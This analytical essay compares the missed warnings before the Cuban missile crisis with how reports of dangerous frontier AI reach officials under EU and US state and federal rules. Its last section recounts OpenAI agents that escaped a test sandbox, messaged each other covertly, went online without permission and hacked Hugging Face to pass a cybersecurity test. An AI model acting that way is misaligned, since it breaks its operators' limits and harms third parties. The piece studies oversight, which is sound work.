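A better reason to fear a later discovery is that more weapons would have arrived. *Cuba 1962* (1964), the CIA's study of the whole build-up, concluded that the longer-range IRBMs were almost certainly on their way when Kennedy imposed the quarantine. On 23 October his advisers expected the *Poltava*, one of the ships they were watching, to be about 1,200 miles from Cuba the next morning. A Soviet general said in 1989 that it had been carrying 20 nuclear warheads. It turned back, but it could have reached Cuba within days if Kennedy had still not known about the missiles.

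Bad weather could plausibly have caused a week's delay. In Lehman's count, the weather was bad on 20 days out of 26. If each day after 14 October had independently had the same chance of bad weather, the chance of seven bad days in a row would have been (20/26)⁷, or about 16 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because his count was for other parts of Cuba and bad days tend to come in spells.

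### Where chance and individuals came in

| What the discovery depended on | What happened | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet camouflage | Soviet crews left missile equipment visible from the air. | They could have covered it before the flight. |
| Soviet air defences | The Soviets did not switch on the integrated system until 27 October. | They could have shot down Heyser's U-2 before it returned with the film. |
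| Weather | The forecast improved for 14 October. | The flight could have waited another week. |
| McCone | He came home and attacked the limits on flights. | Carter had already tried to change them and failed. |
| The flight path | Heyser's actual route crossed the planned one over San Cristóbal. | He could have missed the site. |

The Soviet failure to hide the sites is the hardest of these to explain. To hide the shipments, crews had loaded and unloaded at night and even carried Arctic clothing to suggest a different destination. But analysts in the CIA study found no appreciable effort to hide the missiles from aircraft once they were on the ground. Soviet planners knew what a U-2 could photograph, yet they allowed about two months between the arrival of the first MRBMs and the completion of the programme. The analysts inferred that Moscow expected the United States to accept the missiles,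 or at least not to use force to remove them. General Gribkov, whom Holland cites, says instead that Khrushchev wrongly believed the missiles could be camouflaged.

The crews could hide missiles when they tried. On the morning of 23 October, ExComm heard that three missiles at the most advanced site had disappeared from the latest photographs and that other sites were extensively camouflaged. If the crews had done this in September, the interpreters might have had much less to measure.

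McCone's persistence was a different kind of luck. Kennedy had chosen a Republican who was willing to argue with him and had given McCone direct access, so the system deserves some credit. But it did not require the CIA director to keep disagreeing with almost every expert on the Soviet Union.

Some of these links were more fragile than others. If Heyser had flown safely but missed San Cristóbal, one of the follow-up flights the Special Group already had in mind would probably have found the missiles. If the Soviets had shot Heyser down, Kennedy would have faced an international incident with no photographs to justify the flight, and Rusk's case for staying offshore would have seemed much stronger.

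### Dangers that Washington did not control

The crisis remained dangerous even though the missiles were found in time. On 23 October ExComm discussed what to do if the Soviets fired on a U-2. Kennedy, or McNamara if the President was unavailable, would decide quickly whether to retaliate, and eight attack aircraft stood ready to destroy an SA-2 site within two hours. Four days later a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Anderson, but Kennedy did not retaliate. Khrushchev had not ordered the attack. Moscow had authorised its commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, to use any means of defence except nuclear weapons, and Absher reports that Pliyev's deputy approved the shot.

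Another U-2 pilot, Charles Maultsby, strayed over eastern Siberia the same day on a flight from Alaska towards the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to protect him, but he got back safely.

The greatest danger that day may have been in the Atlantic, where American destroyers dropped practice depth charges, loud but carrying little explosive, to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet submariners have questioned whether Savitsky came that close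 to firing.

Kennedy could reject an air strike, but he had no control over an argument aboard a Soviet submarine, and he could not plan for nuclear weapons in Cuba that his intelligence agencies had missed. The quarantine gave both governments time to negotiate, but each extra day also brought their forces into contact, and some of the commanders could not reach their superiors.

It is less clear how close Kennedy was to attacking. Absher believes that American forces were within 48 to 72 hours of bombing and invading Cuba when Khrushchev gave in. On 27 October he and a colleague had been told to draft an urgent estimate of how Latin American governments would react to an invasion. The request is good evidence that the government was preparing for an invasion, but not that Kennedy had decided to order one. According to Holland, if direct negotiations failed, Kennedy was prepared to have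 the acting secretary-general of the United Nations propose a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey and Cuba, which Kennedy could then accept instead of attacking.

### How the administration hid the photo gap

On 17 September, Rusk told senators that the government had "very firm information" about possible missile sites, "of a most reliable sort". A week earlier, he had helped to cut back the U-2 flights that would have provided such information. After 14 October the U-2 was celebrated, and it was awkward to admit that officials had kept it away from the missiles.

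Robert Kennedy raised the problem on 22 October, before his brother told the public about the missiles. He suggested that flights before the last ten days or two weeks could not have revealed anything. ExComm returned to the problem the next morning, at its first formal meeting. According to McCone's minutes, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, the group agreed to explain the sudden discovery by saying the Soviets had built the sites quickly. It sent McCone to brief congressional leaders and newspaper columnists.

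McCone was a good choice for this because he was a Republican and people knew he had warned about missiles. Zelikow and May, who edited the recording of the meeting, think the Kennedys may have arranged for Robert to ask the question to hear how McCone would answer. The previous afternoon McCone had declined to support a flat claim that the government had had no information.

McNamara had already told reporters that the government had found out only that week because crews could set up, take down and move an MRBM within about six days. The missiles were mobile, but the first equipment had reached San Cristóbal a month before. Kennedy wanted to add that the Soviets could have brought the missiles in by aircraft or submarine without anyone knowing. Zelikow and May point out that the missiles were nearly 75 feet long and would not have fitted in either.

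Kennedy also made a better argument, that finding the missiles two weeks sooner would not have kept them out of Cuba. Garthoff later said much the same. But this argument did not answer the Republicans, who were asking why Kennedy had not known.

Officials had some excuse for a united story on 23 October, when Kennedy needed support from Congress and his allies and did not know how the crisis would end. By February 1963 the danger had passed, but officials were still coordinating their accounts. Bundy wrote an "Eyes Only" memorandum for himself, Rusk, McNamara and McCone, recording that they agreed Kennedy had authorised every flight anyone had asked him for. In the House of Representatives, William Minshall, an Ohio Republican, said that the U-2s had been covering the wrong end of Cuba. McNamara replied that the flight of 5 September had shown no activity and that it had been hurricane season.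 Minshall then produced a weather report showing mostly clear mornings near Havana from 25 September to 2 October.

Senator Keating unintentionally helped the administration. Because he had announced on 10 October that Cuba had six missile bases, journalists focused on where he had got his information and paid less attention to why the government had been so late in finding the missiles itself.

McCone went along with the official version. He told Congress that photographs taken before mid-October would probably not have been clear enough to be conclusive. But Coffey says McCone couldn't resist reminding people that he had been right, and the Kennedys came to resent him. On 4 March 1963 the columnist Marquis Childs wrote about the gap, and the brothers suspected the CIA of giving him the story. "He's a real bastard, that John McCone," the President said on a tape that Holland quotes, and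 Robert remarked that McCone had been useful once.

Nine days later McCone and President Kennedy discussed the Stennis committee's criticism of the CIA, according to a summary in the State Department's *March 1963*. McCone kept his job but lost the trust of both Kennedy brothers. When an interviewer asked Robert Kennedy in 1965 how much validity there was in McCone's belief that he had foreseen the missiles, Kennedy answered, "None." In *Thirteen Days* he claimed that no official had ever suggested to the President that the build-up would include missiles, although McCone had done so in August.

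### Learning from a success

One good outcome is weak evidence that a system is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound system would get through a crisis like this 95 per cent of the time and a poor one 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after one success, put the chance that the system was sound at only about 61 per cent. To learn more, they would have to look at how it succeeded, including the flights that officials did not request and the near-disasters.

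The cover-up made this much harder. Wohlstetter relied largely on what McNamara and other defence officials had told Congress in 1963, so she believed that U-2 flights over Cuba had increased to one a week in September, and she blamed the gaps on weather. She suspected that politics had affected the schedule, but she knew nothing of the meeting in Bundy's office on 10 September. She listed the hurricane season and the loss of the U-2 over China as bad luck, but she could not compare them with the decision to restrict flights. The CIA used her essay, which ended with the comforting thought that "we do learn from one crisis to the next", to train its officers.

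Congress published a long investigation of Pearl Harbor, which let Wohlstetter trace individual messages from interception to delivery. Officials had less reason to open their files after the Cuban crisis, and more reason to protect the crisis's reputation as a success. When the CIA drew up its own account of the U-2 flights in March 1963, Alexis Johnson of the State Department objected that recording who had taken which position would serve no useful purpose.

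Coffey has some sympathy for historians who paid the gap little attention, and asks why experts should spend more time than they must on an intelligence failure that did not happen. One reason is that the same rules and habits could have caused a real failure if the bad weather had lasted another week.

After the crisis, Kennedy changed how he handled reconnaissance flights. He told ExComm "we can't have this thing every morning", meaning the argument over whether to send aircraft. His officials began to work out which Soviet weapons had to leave Cuba and to plan reconnaissance around them. When photographs of departing ships showed that the Soviets were taking the nuclear missiles home, he shifted the search to the bombers and other weapons still on the island.

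## Who must be warned about dangerous AI, and must they act?

In October 1962 the final recipient of the warning about Cuba was President Kennedy, who had the power to respond and had told the public that he would. Warnings about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually start inside the companies that build these models, because their staff can test a model before anyone outside sees it. A company may then have to tell a state emergency office, a financial regulator or the European Commission, depending on where it does business and what has gone wrong. Legislators have told some of these recipients to accept and read reports, but have not told any of them to decide whether a dangerous model should stay in use.

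Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide what, when and how to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

### The channels in December 2026

Statutes use "shall" for what an official must do and "may" for what the official can choose to do. The table applies this distinction to the main channels. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers' main duties in Illinois begin a year later.

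| Channel | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What the recipient may do | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death, serious harm or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, among others | The European Commission's AI Office | Demand documents, test the model, ask for its withdrawal, fine the company | No fixed response |
| EU AI Act, qualified alerts | Most of the scientific panel suspects a concrete risk | The AI Office | The same | Inform the AI Board of any measures |
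| California SB 53, incidents | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | Pass the report to the governor, legislature, federal government or state agencies | Review it and publish an anonymised annual report |
| California SB 53, internal use | The developer has assessed catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | Office of Emergency Services | No action specified | Keep the summary secure |
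| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Write rules and enforce some duties | Provide a reporting channel |
| Illinois SB 315 | A critical safety incident; an annual audit | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Check the audit for breaches | Provide a reporting channel and publish an annual report |
| White House accord | No report to government among the main pledges | An independent oversight committee | Judge whether companies keep the accord | Nothing legally binding |
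| Super Intelligence Force | An incident involving an advanced model | The Force, through a system still in preparation | Recommend a federal response | Report on AI's risks within 120 days |
| US centre for AI standards (CAISSI) | Voluntary testing | The Commerce Department | Test models and advise | No duty to intervene |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary testing | The British government | Test models and advise | No duty to intervene |
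| US–China channel | An AI incident | The other government | Respond diplomatically | No duty under domestic law |

### Most state reports need a victim

California was the first of the three states to legislate. The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a developer doesn't have to file an incident report because a capability has emerged. It has to file one after a critical safety incident, which the law defines as one of four events:

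- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

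A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Only deception by a model can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

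The other two states adopted much of this. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and its definitions, as given in an article by the insurance publisher IRMI, follow California's almost word for word. The states differ more on how quickly developers must report. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will also allow 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' summary of their bill. California also has a 24-hour limit for such emergencies, but requires the developer to tell whichever police or safety agency is appropriate.

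Three federal agencies have written a definition that fits the problem better. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody is hurt. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. But the practices are voluntary, so the broadest trigger in the United States comes with no duty to report.

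### What the state offices do with a report

Under *California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in its database of AI legislation, the state's Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The office or the attorney general "may transmit" a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office can therefore meet its duty by reading a report and filing it, as long as the incident appears in the anonymised annual report it must produce from January 2027.

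It also has no power under SB 53 to order a developer to stop. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report, making false statements or breaking its own published safety rules, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, so even for the smallest of them the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

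New York's office will have more room to develop. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as sharing enforcement with the attorney general, and it can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act. Those rules could perhaps specify what its own staff do when a report arrives. For now, the law requires the office to set up a channel through which developers and the public can report an incident's date, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items and describes a further reporting channel.

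Illinois added a requirement that large developers have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must report on material deviations from the law and on conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the emergency agency and the attorney general will receive a redacted copy, while the developer keeps the full one. An audit can show that a company broke its own rules, but an annual audit will often come too late to affect what happens to a particular model.

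### Brussels can intervene but does not have to

The European Union's AI Act gives officials far stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in California's law is ten times that amount.

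Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must assess and reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As in California, an incident usually involves harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Act also allows a warning before harm occurs. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel needs only reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of members must agree, which would mean 31 of the 60. The experts do not work inside the companies, so someone must also give them enough information to raise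 their suspicions.

An alert gives the Commission a series of choices. The European Commission's page *Article 90* says it can assess the matter and take appropriate measures. The Act's text, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says it "may exercise the powers" in the articles that follow. The Commission may demand documents under Article 91, and the AI Office may test the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

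The AI Office must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, of any measure it takes. But Article 90 does not require the Commission to take a measure, and it sets no deadline for deciding whether to take one. This also limits what a court could do, because under the EU treaties governments and others can sue the Commission for failing to act only if it had a duty to act.

### Following one report

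Suppose that in early January 2027 a large Californian developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company defined in advance. Nobody has used the model for harm, and it has not tried to deceive its developer.

The first duties fall on the company. Under SB 53 it must have published a framework that explains how it sets such thresholds and what precautions follow. The framework must also describe how the company reviews those precautions when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively itself. The company must follow its framework, and California can fine it for breaking, for example, a promise not to release such a model without certain safeguards. But the company decides what to promise, and it may change the framework if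 it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The finding is not a critical safety incident, so the 15-day limit does not apply. It may still reach the Office of Emergency Services, because every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their own, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the last summary went out at the end of December, the next might not arrive until the end of March. The company could also leave the finding out by arguing that the danger would come from releasing the model, not from using it internally.

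If the summary arrives, the office must restrict access to staff who need to know. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries, and the clause that lets officials send reports to the governor or the federal government does not include the summaries either. An employee responsible for assessing such risks could go to the attorney general or a federal authority and would have legal protection against retaliation. That would bring the warning to someone more powerful, but SB 53 still would not let the attorney general order the company to stop using the model. In California, the company is therefore left to make whatever decision it had promised to make.

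The company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk. It would probably have sent this notice already, because it can predict how much computing power it will use. Officials would learn from the notice that a very capable model exists, but not that it has passed a test on biological weapons. If the company disputes the classification and its arguments are too weak, the Commission "shall" reject them. This is the only mandatory decision on this route, and it concerns which rules apply to the model.

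Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks before they put it on the European market. That report should include the finding. The AI Office could then test the model, and the Commission could ask the company to hold it back. Unlike in California, the warning would reach officials who can stop the release, but they would not have to act on it.

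Most of this would change if California's government adopted the advice it received in November from a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. The panel proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the panel wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours and to prove that they can shut their models down. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In the example, officials would still have to learn of the finding, so a shorter reporting deadline would achieve little unless legislators also widened the definition of an incident.

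### Washington's recipients

Federal officials have relied more on agreements and public statements than on law. At the end of September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to do so, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. They have since said that the teams and auditors will be in place by the end of the year and that the committee will meet by 31 January 2027. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment to self-police, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

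In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it could pass a warning directly to them. But according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter is to review how companies report incidents and to recommend better responses "under existing authorities".

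The Force soon sounded more demanding, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website. It declared that every AI company must report such incidents and fix them. The statement called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days run out on 12 February 2027. On 12 November, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who is designing the reporting system, was still describing progress on national standards (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

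By then the Force had softened its approach. In October its leaders had warned that they would not tolerate late notification, but in November officials on the Force urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The proposal is defensible because companies that expect a lawsuit will write less in their reports. A candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that this would be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to a safety researcher. However, limiting liability also means that the government gives up some of its leverage over the companies that caused the harm.

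The federal body with the most relevant expertise is in a weak position. This is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses new models and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, found in November that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year. Federal testing before release is voluntary for companies. CAISSI's staff had also been asked informally to report to a White House office. Some observers thought this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

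CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times its budget. The institute is part of a government department and is not a regulator. It can test the models that companies share with it and warn ministers about what it finds, but it cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

China and the United States have begun to build a channel of their own. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced a line of communication for AI incidents after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. Such a line could keep one government from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack. But the government receiving a message cannot switch off a model in the other country, so the sender would still decide whether to stop it.

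### The International AI Safety Report as an estimate

Incident reports describe single events. The nearest thing AI governance has to a national intelligence estimate is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments commissioned it after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 96 experts reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026.

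Like the Board of National Estimates, the experts gather scattered evidence and try to agree on what it means, but they are more open about disagreement. The estimate of September 1962 went out without a dissent or a mention of McCone's view, while Bengio's writers describe where experts disagree. They also share Kent's difficulty with new evidence. OpenAI announced striking results from its o3 model after the experts had finished the first edition, and Bengio had to add a separate note. He has since published shorter updates between editions, which the Board had refused to do in 1962.

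The comparison fails because the two have different kinds of readers. The Board wrote for Kennedy and a few officials, who had asked the question it was answering. Bengio's report is for policymakers in any country. It does not recommend policies, and no government has to reply. A minister can agree with all of it and still assume that someone else is responsible for acting.

The first edition does explain why officials hesitate. They face what Bengio and his colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to protect anyone. The report suggests that governments could ease the dilemma by agreeing on precautions now and applying them only when new evidence of danger appears.

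### Proposals for a recipient who must act

Holden Karnofsky (2024) set out this idea for the Carnegie Endowment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises to have specific protections in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on what to do when one does. Many companies have adopted their own versions, and SB 53 makes their promises enforceable to a degree. To oblige a public official to make a decision, legislators would have to specify both the "if" and the person who must respond.

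Planning for emergencies would make that person's decision easier. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues propose that the US government prepare for three cases: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Officials would work out beforehand how they might detect and respond to each case. In 1962 Kennedy benefited from plans of this kind for Berlin. Officials could still choose not to use a plan, though, and they would need some rule for deciding that the emergency had begun.

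Outside evaluators could supply the finding that starts the process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. They could learn of a dangerous result on the day of the test instead of waiting for the company's quarterly summary. Keeping them independent is difficult. Rif Saurous, of the evaluator METR, told California senators in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they will be invited back. Newsom's panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies and be able to revoke their licences. Outside evaluation works best if there is also a public recipient for the findings.

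### False alarms

Dangerous models may be rare, and tests make mistakes. Take some invented figures. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are truly dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones:

*real alarms = 20 × 0.90 = 18*
*false alarms = 980 × 0.05 = 49*

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, would be real. A law that shut down every model that tested positive would be wrong almost three times in four. If evaluators retested the flagged models and the errors in the two rounds were independent, about 16 real alarms and two or three false ones would remain, so 87 per cent would be real. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a second team may well use similar questions and have the same blind spots.

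This is a good argument against automatic shutdowns but a much weaker one against a duty to decide. An official who must examine each alarm and give a reasoned answer within, say, ten days can answer that the model is safe. Sixty-seven such reviews would be a much smaller burden than 49 needless shutdowns. Officials who see mostly false alarms may still begin to dismiss them without proper review, as analysts came to discount refugees' reports from Cuba.

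### Premature rules

Legislators may also write the condition badly because they do not yet know which abilities matter. California and the EU both decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training. Computation is easy to measure, but a developer may find a way to build a dangerous model with less of it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Officials may also assume that whatever a narrow rule leaves out is safe.

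Legislators who wait until they understand the danger well may have to write the rule during an emergency. While the danger is still uncertain, a duty to review and decide works better than a fixed technical remedy, because the official can use the best evidence available at the time. New York's rule-making power may help, since its office can revise details without a new statute.

### Concentrated power

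An official who can switch off a leading AI system could use this power to punish a company, protect its rival or silence a product that embarrasses the government. The worry about CAISSI's reports to the White House is a smaller version of this concern. In 1962 the decision was Kennedy's alone, and people who praise that arrangement know how he used it. A different president might have listened to the advisers who wanted to bomb Cuba.

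Leaving the decision with companies also concentrates power, in executives who profit if the model stays in use. Legislators could limit the official's power by making a shutdown order expire after a few days unless a court renews it, and by requiring written reasons whether the official acts or not. Requiring reasons for inaction is less familiar, and nobody had to give any for the photo gap of 1962. But an official can use secret reasons for protection as easily as be exposed by them, so somebody outside the agency, such as a legislative committee, would need access to them.

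Newsom's panel has proposed a power to shut systems down but no duty to decide whether to use it. In Washington, even modest legislation faces a president who opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. He sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support compulsory incident reports to Congress and perhaps "kill switches". Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, Congress would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

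## Who decided when AI systems raised alarms in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to respond to several alarms about its own systems. In July it discovered that its AI agents, models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into another company's computers. By mid-August it knew that an agent had got into an Australian government website in June. It had also found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

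| Episode | Who noticed | Who else learned of it, and when | Who could act | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI staff saw early signs from May; Hugging Face found the break-in | Hugging Face learned who was responsible on 20 July, the public on 21 July | OpenAI | To continue the tests on 27 June, stop them by 20 July and announce a wider pause on 18 August |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, by 12 August | An Australian agency on 10 September, the Prime Minister's office nine days later | OpenAI over its agents, Canberra over its website | Canberra opened investigations and ordered repairs |
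| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, by 6 August | The public on 7 August | OpenAI | To declare the model "Critical" on 1 September and begin a restricted release on 3 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several earlier occasions when the company's staff had seen that something was wrong.

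Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and getting online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and found agents exchanging messages there too. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The test measured how well models could hack, so staff may have taken signs of hacking as evidence that the test was working. Analysts in 1962 made a similar mistake when they thought an anti-aircraft site near Sagua la Grande explained the refugees' reports of missiles.

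On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although more junior staff had already come across it. In 1962 the analysts' suspicion about San Cristóbal was also slow to reach anyone who could act on it. But OpenAI's precaution would have been easier to take, since it only had to leave a test switched off, whereas the analysts needed the President to approve a dangerous flight.

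Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials, heard that it already had, and so learned that its own agents were the attackers.

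OpenAI had stopped the tests by 20 July, 23 days after its on-call staff had advised against stopping them. It told the public on 21 July in a notice that it updated over the following weeks (OpenAI, 2026), and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

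### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They reported that, except where noted, the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

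However, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) also pointed out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had defined this period. It began on the day OpenAI restarted the tests and ended six days before the alert that finally made it stop them. The investigators could therefore study the agents' actions in detail, but their remit excluded the decision of 27 June, the repairs of 5 July and the response after 19 July.

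Even so, OpenAI was more open than the Kennedy administration. It published the on-call staff's mistaken advice within two months, whereas Kennedy's officials were still hiding their restrictions on U-2 flights in the spring of 1963. CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI brought in, checked some of OpenAI's main findings. But outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI for the account of how its staff handled the warnings.

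METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These investigations could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a law requiring companies to accept an investigation after any incident above a set severity. The model would be the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Such a law would have prevented OpenAI from choosing which week to leave open to inspection.

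### A 30-minute rule

OpenAI has changed how its staff should respond to such signs. The most serious alerts now page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever set it off. The company also promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report to their superiors and to clarify who may stop or restart the work.

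This rule is the closest thing to an obligated decision in the three episodes. It sets a condition and a deadline, and staff who are still in doubt at the deadline are supposed to stop. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real. If the rule had covered that alert, OpenAI would have expected them to pause the test.

The company can follow such a rule because stopping a test does little harm and staff can restart it the next day. Kennedy could not have answered every unexplained report from Cuba with a confrontation.

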